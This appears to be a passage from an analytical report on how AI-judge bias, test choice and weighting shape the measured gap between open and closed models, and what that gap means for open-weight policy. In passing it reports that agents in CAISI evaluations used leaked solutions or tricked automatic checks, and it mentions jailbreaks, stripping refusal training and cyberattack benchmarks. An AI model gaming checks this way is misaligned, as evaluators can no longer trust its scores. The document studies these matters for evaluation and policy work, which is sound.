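| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long business projects | Open-ended rubric and pairwise comparison | Panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini |
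| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long documents | Open-ended rubric | GPT-5.6 Luna |

Programs grade 40% of the index, AI judges with an answer key grade 25%, and open-ended grading covers the other 35%. The 35% figure is a little too high, because program tests determine part of each FrontierCode score.

Every judge is a closed model, and GPT models are the only judges on tests worth 45% of the index. Only AA-Briefcase uses judges from several model families. For each verdict on that test, Artificial Analysis draws one judge from a panel of three, which it says reduces bias towards submissions from the judge's own family.

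Two comparisons of judges bear on the index, but neither isolates the judge's effect on the gap between open and closed models. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grader models and reported that rankings stayed "largely consistent" while scores rose slightly. Those results don't show whether the gap changed, and the company updated one of the benchmarks at the same time. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, grades it with Gemini 3.5 Flash instead of a GPT model, but it also gives the tested models the documents in a different form, so either change could explain a difference in scores.

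### How far a biased judge could move the index

In an average of percentage scores, an error on one part counts only in proportion to that part's weight. If open-ended grading makes up a share *w* of the index and the judges add *d* points to the closed model's lead there, then

change in the index gap = *w* × *d*

A *d* of 4 is close to the 4.6 points that GPT-5 added to its own HealthBench score. A *d* of 7 is close to the 7.7 points by which the closed models' average lead on ProactBench differed between the GPT and Kimi judges.

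| Part of the index affected | Share | Bias of 4 points | Bias of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open-ended tests | 35% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Open-ended tests that a GPT model grades alone | 20% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| The Claude judges' third of AA-Briefcase | 5% | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Even if the judges favoured the closed leader by 7 points on every open-ended test, they would account for 2.5 points of October's 12-point gap, or about a fifth. They would have to favour it by 34 points on every open-ended test to create the whole gap. The best closed score rose by roughly 9 points in the 3.4 months between March and June. At that pace, an error of 1.4 to 2.5 points corresponds to about two to four weeks of lag.

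The direct effect of family preference is probably much smaller, because the most influential judge comes from a different company than the leading model. A GPT judge that favours GPT models would have raised GPT-6 Astra's score, but Astra was still a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 in October, so removing the bias would leave the gap at 12. Only the Claude judges on the AA-Briefcase panel could favour Claude as a model from their own family. The larger figures in the first row would require the GPT and Gemini judges to favour Claude over Kimi too, perhaps because they prefer closed models' work in general. There is little evidence for such a preference.

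The calculation is only approximate for some tests. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A bias of 70 Elo points, roughly GPT-4's estimated bias toward its own model family on MT-Bench, would add 3.5 points out of 100 to the AA-Briefcase score and about half a point to the index.

On GDP.pdf, a small bias in judging each criterion can produce a much larger bias in the pass rate, because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 per task. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time and successes are independent, it passes 25% of tasks. A judge that raised the 90% to 92% would lift the pass rate to 34%. GDP.pdf makes up only 5% of the index, so the index would change by about 0.4 points. FrontierCode has a similar rule (failing one blocking check scores zero) and three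 times the weight, so a strict or lenient judge could matter more there.

Reference-answer grading adds almost nothing to these figures. In the cybersecurity audit, disagreements between judges could have changed the gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 by 0.64 points. That comes to only 0.16 points when applied to a quarter of the index.

A bias of 1.4 to 2.5 points is small compared with a gap of 12 or 19 points, but not compared with the 3-point gaps of July and October. The older versions of the index used different weights, so the same calculation doesn't carry over exactly. Still, anyone who concluded from those versions that open models had nearly caught up was relying on a gap small enough that judge bias could have produced or hidden it.

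### Larger distortions than the judge

The choice of tests has a much greater effect on the measured gap. The analysis of 17 benchmarks compared nine public tests with eight private ones, whose questions are wholly or partly secret. For each benchmark, it used a series of target scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each target and the first open model reaching it. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 reached several targets 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview passed them in September 2024. By 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

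AI judges can't explain that difference, because all 17 tests have definite answers. A likely reason is that developers of open models practise more on public benchmarks, or filter them out of their training data less thoroughly. Epoch AI cites the same pattern as a reason its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

Some of the difference could have other causes. Several evaluators run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests are also not fully private, and the known leaks mostly favour closed models. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material. The comparison uses only about 110 data points. Claude Opus 4.7 first chose which ones to include, and the analysts then checked its choices and overruled some.

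In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave private tests more weight "to prevent gaming", and since October, tests with private questions or held-out answers have made up 60% of its index. This may partly explain why the gap grew so much in version 5, but the new tests also cover different skills.

The measured gap also depends on which skills are tested, even when the grading and the secrecy of the questions are the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both have public questions, and Artificial Analysis runs them with the same agent software and grades both with a program. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, ahead of every closed model, but scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The science test counts for 15% of the overall score and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%. Swapping these weights would narrow Kimi's overall gap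 to Claude Opus 5.5 by at least 1.25 points, nearly as much as removing a 4-point bias from every open-ended test.

Lambert objected in April 2026 to treating the gap as a single distance, arguing that the industry's focus shifts every 12 to 18 months and that open developers catch up on the current set of tasks while closed ones move to the next. Lambert expects open models to struggle most in specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is harder to get. Results since then have been mixed. Open models did well on GDPval-AA's office tasks, and their largest shortfalls in version 5 were on science and expert exam questions.

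A single model's overall score can hide just as much variation. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall, but Raschka's breakdown gives it 41 for knowledge work and 13 for science.

Several other choices also move the figures by more than a judge plausibly could:

- **What counts as open.** When version 5 came out, Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Among models that people could already download, the best score was 32, which made the gap 26 points instead of 12.
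- **How long the model thinks.** Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, at about a tenth of the cost. At low effort, it would trail Kimi by 11 points.
- **Whether the model can see.** HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images among its 1,000. A text-only model receives only the words but still loses points for wrong answers.
- **Which closed models exist in public.** Epoch notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Every published gap leaves these out and so understates the distance to the companies' best work, by an unknown amount.

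### The figures without open-ended grading

Removing every open-ended test would leave Epoch's estimate at about four months, or six under the stricter rule. The lags of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private tests wouldn't change.

For the Artificial Analysis index, the October scores allow a rough calculation. On three tests that need no open-ended judge, the leader and the best open-weight model scored as follows:

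| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Difference | Weight | Points of the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 34 | 25 | 15% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 37 | 31 | 10% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61 | 45 | 16 | 10% | 1.6 |

Together they account for about 8.5 of the 12 points. Three more tests would remain. Opus leads all models on AA-Omniscience, Kimi leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a Gemini model leads on AutomationBench-AA. If Opus and Kimi tied on those three, the average gap across the remaining 65% of the index would be 13 points, slightly larger than the published gap. For the gap to disappear, Opus would have to trail Kimi by an average of 56 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, a deficit that is hardly possible for the index's top model.

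The shortfall is even clearer among open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied for the top score of 32 but scored 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 46 points behind Opus.

Claims that open models have caught up with closed ones depend more on AI judges. The near-tie on GDPval-AA is based entirely on AI judges' comparisons, so excluding AI-judged results would remove it from the evidence. The 3-point gap on the old index would need recalculating, because that index included GDPval-AA. The remaining evidence on office work would be AutomationBench-AA, where Kimi K3 led in July but Google's Gemini 4 Argon was ahead by late October with 78%.

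## What this means for policy claims about open-weight risk

Governments and AI companies cite the gap between open and closed models when they argue about whether developers should release the weights of powerful models. If open models are far behind, a new release seems to add little danger, and defenders have time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. If open models are only a few months behind, people will soon be able to download models with dangerous abilities, and nobody can recall those models once they are released.

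Officials also use the gap to discourage people from adopting foreign models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

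In official evaluations, AI judges mostly grade how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, rather than what it can do.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration built its July 2024 report on open weights around this idea. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government instead monitor open models, including how long they take to match closed ones. The agency relied on public comments and published research and ran no model tests, so it did not use an AI judge of its own.

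Marginal risk and the open-closed gap are different comparisons, because a model can be far behind the best closed models and still add a lot to what attackers have. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best closed models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, reached step 11. Kimi K3 was therefore 11.5 steps behind the closed models, but its release offered 6 more steps to an attacker who had been relying on GLM-5.2.

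The evaluators also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Most attackers can't do that, so the measured lead overstates how much more help they would get from closed models than from open ones. An attacker who can get around the safeguards gains less from an open release, but could still avoid monitoring by running the open model privately.

A more direct approach is to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. NIST has published a draft guide to such studies and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

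### What the official lag figures measure

CAISI estimates how far Chinese models trail American ones, which is close to the open-closed gap because the leading Chinese models it has tested are open-weight. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The same month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In October, Epoch AI added an estimate for GLM-5.3 to its *Open-weight models* page.

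| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

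An AI judge has very little influence on CAISI's overall figures. Of the nine tests behind the DeepSeek V4 result, CAISI describes only one, FrontierScience, as graded by a model, and it doesn't name the model's family. The judge decides whether short answers to science olympiad problems are correct, which leaves little room for the judge's own preferences to affect the score.

CAISI gives equal weight to each field and to each test within a field, so FrontierScience counts for about a tenth of DeepSeek's overall result. DeepSeek scored 74% on that test. If the judge had wrongly failed 2% of its answers, correcting the mistake would raise DeepSeek's overall rating by roughly 2 points, compared with GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points.

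The choice of tests mattered far more than the judge's model family. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which CAISI had committed to in advance and which included private ones, the lag was eight months. Officials could have cited either figure for the same model, depending on whether they wanted to call the gap large or small.

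The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, emphasises that nobody can recall open weights once they are released and that users can remove safeguards from open models more easily than from closed ones. The report summarises other people's research, so AI judges could affect its conclusions only through the studies it cites.

### Cyber tests mostly check whether the attack works

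A program can usually check success in a cyber test easily. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, checks for 16 signs of progress, up to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 ran such code on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. Because a program checks these results, an AI judge's preference for Kimi's writing style couldn't have changed them.

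AISI likewise counted how many of 70 short tasks a model solved and how many steps it completed in simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on.

Epoch's figure comes from its Cyber ECI, a version of its capabilities index for cyber skills. GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, a longer lag than the four months Epoch had estimated for general ability. In a separate study, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

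The judge's model family therefore has little effect on these figures, but other errors remain. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later, and no AI judge was involved that could explain the change. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

AISI estimates that a full network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though extra attempts won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

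Models can also cheat. CAISI searched the records of its earlier tests and found agents that had used leaked solutions or tricked the automatic checks. It used an AI tool to find suspicious cases and people to confirm them. The search therefore still depends on an AI judge, since human reviewers can't correct a case that the tool never flags. If the tool were more likely to overlook cheating by models from its own family, those models' scores would be too high.

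### Harm, refusal and censorship

CAISI's tests of safeguards depend more on AI judges. CAISI sent models 30 malicious cyber requests and a set of sensitive biology questions, then used "model graders" to judge whether each answer fully complied. It doesn't name the graders' model family in its report. With 30 cyber requests, changing one verdict moves a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests but answered more of the biology questions than the American models. CAISI also used a more mechanical measure, counting the relevant keywords in each answer, and GLM-5.2 again gave more detail on biology. The American models had their companies' additional safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. Any judge should recognise an answer that a filter has blocked, so family preference probably explains little of that difference.

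Claims about biological risk are more vulnerable to a judge's errors than claims about cyber risk, because an evaluator can run an attack program in an isolated test system but can't safely carry out dangerous biological instructions to see whether they work. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer still counts against the model.

A refusal rate is also a poor measure of what a determined attacker can do with an open-weight model. CAISI and AISI point out that people with the weights can remove refusal training. If a judge puts the refusal rate at 80% when it is really 60%, the error matters to a school choosing a chatbot but matters little to an attacker who plans to remove the refusals.

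Refusal can also be easier to measure from a model's actions than from its words. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether seven open-weight models would fetch a web page in response to a harmful request. In about a third of the cases where a model fetched a page, it also refused in writing. A judge that read only the text could have recorded a refusal, even though the log showed that the model had already fetched the page.

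On censorship, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese government talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones. American models did so in 2% to 3% of answers. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, on a larger set of questions. CAISI doesn't name the grader in its summary of that evaluation.

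Ratios between small percentages are sensitive to small errors. Twelve percent is four times 3%, but if the judge had missed enough talking points in the American answers to raise their figure from 3% to 5%, the ratio would fall to 2.4. CAISI's best-known DeepSeek result is much less sensitive to such errors. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Even if the judge had overstated DeepSeek's compliance by 10 points and understated the American models' compliance by 10 points, the difference would still be 66 points.

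A closed American judge might not be neutral about Chinese politics, either. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's views in Chinese than in English. A model that repeats a talking point might also fail to notice it when grading. If the judge missed a third of the talking points in every model's answers, true rates of 12% and 3% would be measured as 8% and 2%. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 9 points to 6.

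### What happens when researchers change the grader

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) provides the clearest test of a second judge. Al Hasan and Biswas gave open-weight models harmless and harmful prompts and had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B label each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. The two judges' measurements of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their measurements of how often each model produced harmful content had a correlation of only 0.356.

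Most of the disagreement concerned answers that gave indirect help or mixed help with warnings. The Llama judge found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to one set of toxic prompts, while the Qwen judge found it in 1.12%. Family preference could explain this gap, but so could a Llama judge that is lenient with every model. The Qwen judge's rate is about ten times the Llama judge's, but the difference is only about one percentage point, so a policy claim could make the gap sound alarming or trivial depending on which figure it reports.

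One of the researchers checked 50 cases where the judges had disagreed, and reported siding with Llama in 47 and with Qwen in 41. These numbers can't both be right, because a person can agree with at most one of two conflicting labels, so the counts should add up to 50 or less. The check therefore doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

Changing the grader can reverse which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which fixed rules counted an attack as successful 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%. Both tested models come from the same company and neither is related to ChatGPT, so family preference probably doesn't explain the reversal.

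Other studies found more stable results:

- *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a Claude judge on five models from other companies. GPT-4o re-graded 250 answers and supported the main results. The Claude judge also agreed closely with a person about which answers were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.86.
- *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested whether models treat countries even-handedly in political conflicts. A judge from Anthropic and GLM-4.7, from China's Z.ai, ranked the models consistently. Hiding the countries' names had only a small effect on the scores.
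- *Before Retrieval Begins* used GPT-4o to judge harm and found substantial agreement with Claude, Gemini and a person.

The *Poli-Bias* result is reassuring for claims about censorship, because we might expect an American judge and a Chinese one to disagree most on that topic. But two judges could rank the models in the same order and still differ on the size of the gap.

Judges do much worse on answers produced under attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, all from four open-weight models, and found only 22% harmful. Four specialised safety judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The test was unusually hard because it left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right.

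The same study found that judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the answer, and this could distort a comparison between open and closed models. Even a judge that treats every model alike can do so if attackers get more attempts at one of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an evaluator counts an attack as successful if any attempt gets flagged. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

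1 − 0.99^*n*

for *n* attempts. That is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. Evaluators can attack an open-weight model on their own machines as often as they like, while a closed model's owner may suspend their account. An evaluator who made 100 attempts on the open model and 10 on the closed one would make the open model look much less safe, even if neither had given a harmful answer.

Open-weight judges can favour models from their own family in safety tests too. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), some open models judged that models from their own family had refused harmful requests when a ChatGPT judge disagreed. An evaluator can't make a safety test neutral just by choosing an open judge.

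An official body also cannot rely on a judge to apply the definition of harm it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the instructions defined safety differently from how they had learned it. Two agencies with different rules could therefore get similar scores from the same judge, and those scores might follow neither agency's rules.

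One remedy is to measure how much a model changes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied how extra training on a narrow task can make open-weight models misbehave on unrelated ones. They cite earlier work in which re-grading the same answers substantially changed the measured rate of misbehaviour. In their own tests, they had GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B each grade a model before and after the extra training, then averaged the changes the two judges measured.

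If a judge raises a model's scores before and after a change by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other removes this bias, even when the judge and model belong to the same family. The method suits questions such as how much more harmful an open-weight model becomes after someone modifies it. It doesn't show whether the original was safer than a closed model.

### Who pays for an error in the gap

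If the measured gap in ability is larger than the real one, defenders may think they have more time than they do. A hospital or water company might postpone security work and face an attack before it is ready. Buyers may also pay for a closed service when a cheaper open model would have met their needs, and open developers would lose those customers.

If the measured gap is smaller than the real one, lawmakers may restrict open models because of abilities the models don't have yet. That would hurt researchers who need access to the weights and organisations that can't send private data to an outside company. Underestimating the gap could also weaken safeguards on closed models, since a company might argue that blocking a dangerous request is pointless when an open model can answer it equally well.

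In cyber policy, an AI judge is unlikely to cause either error. The risk is greater when someone uses a general index to estimate how much time defenders have. In the Artificial Analysis index, judge bias could plausibly shift the measured lag by about two to four weeks, up to a quarter of a four-month preparation period.

Errors in safety tests affect different people depending on which model the judge favors. If the judge is too lenient with a closed model from its own family, it exposes that model's users to harm and makes open competitors look worse by comparison. If it is too lenient with an open model trained on its outputs, a school or company could adopt that model without the extra filters it needs.

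### The arguments for open release and for limits

Supporters of open release point to its benefits and argue that critics often judge a new model as if attackers had no other tools. AISI lists benefits including private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, and some safety research that needs access to the weights. Users also get a model that its developer can't later change or withdraw. Restrictions would take these benefits away from everybody, while attackers could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

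Those who favour limits emphasise that a release is permanent. If a closed model proves more dangerous than expected, its owner can add safeguards, block users or withdraw it, but none of this works on copies of an open model. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A lag of four to seven months gives them less time than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

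The release of GLM-5.3 tested both positions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the threat might be overstated, noting that Kimi K3 failed to execute arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

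That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Kimi K3 was a different model and Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks. But two weeks is also short compared with a lag of six to seven months, and safeguards added in that time have limited use if people can remove them after downloading the weights. A delay helps more if defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before everyone else gets access.
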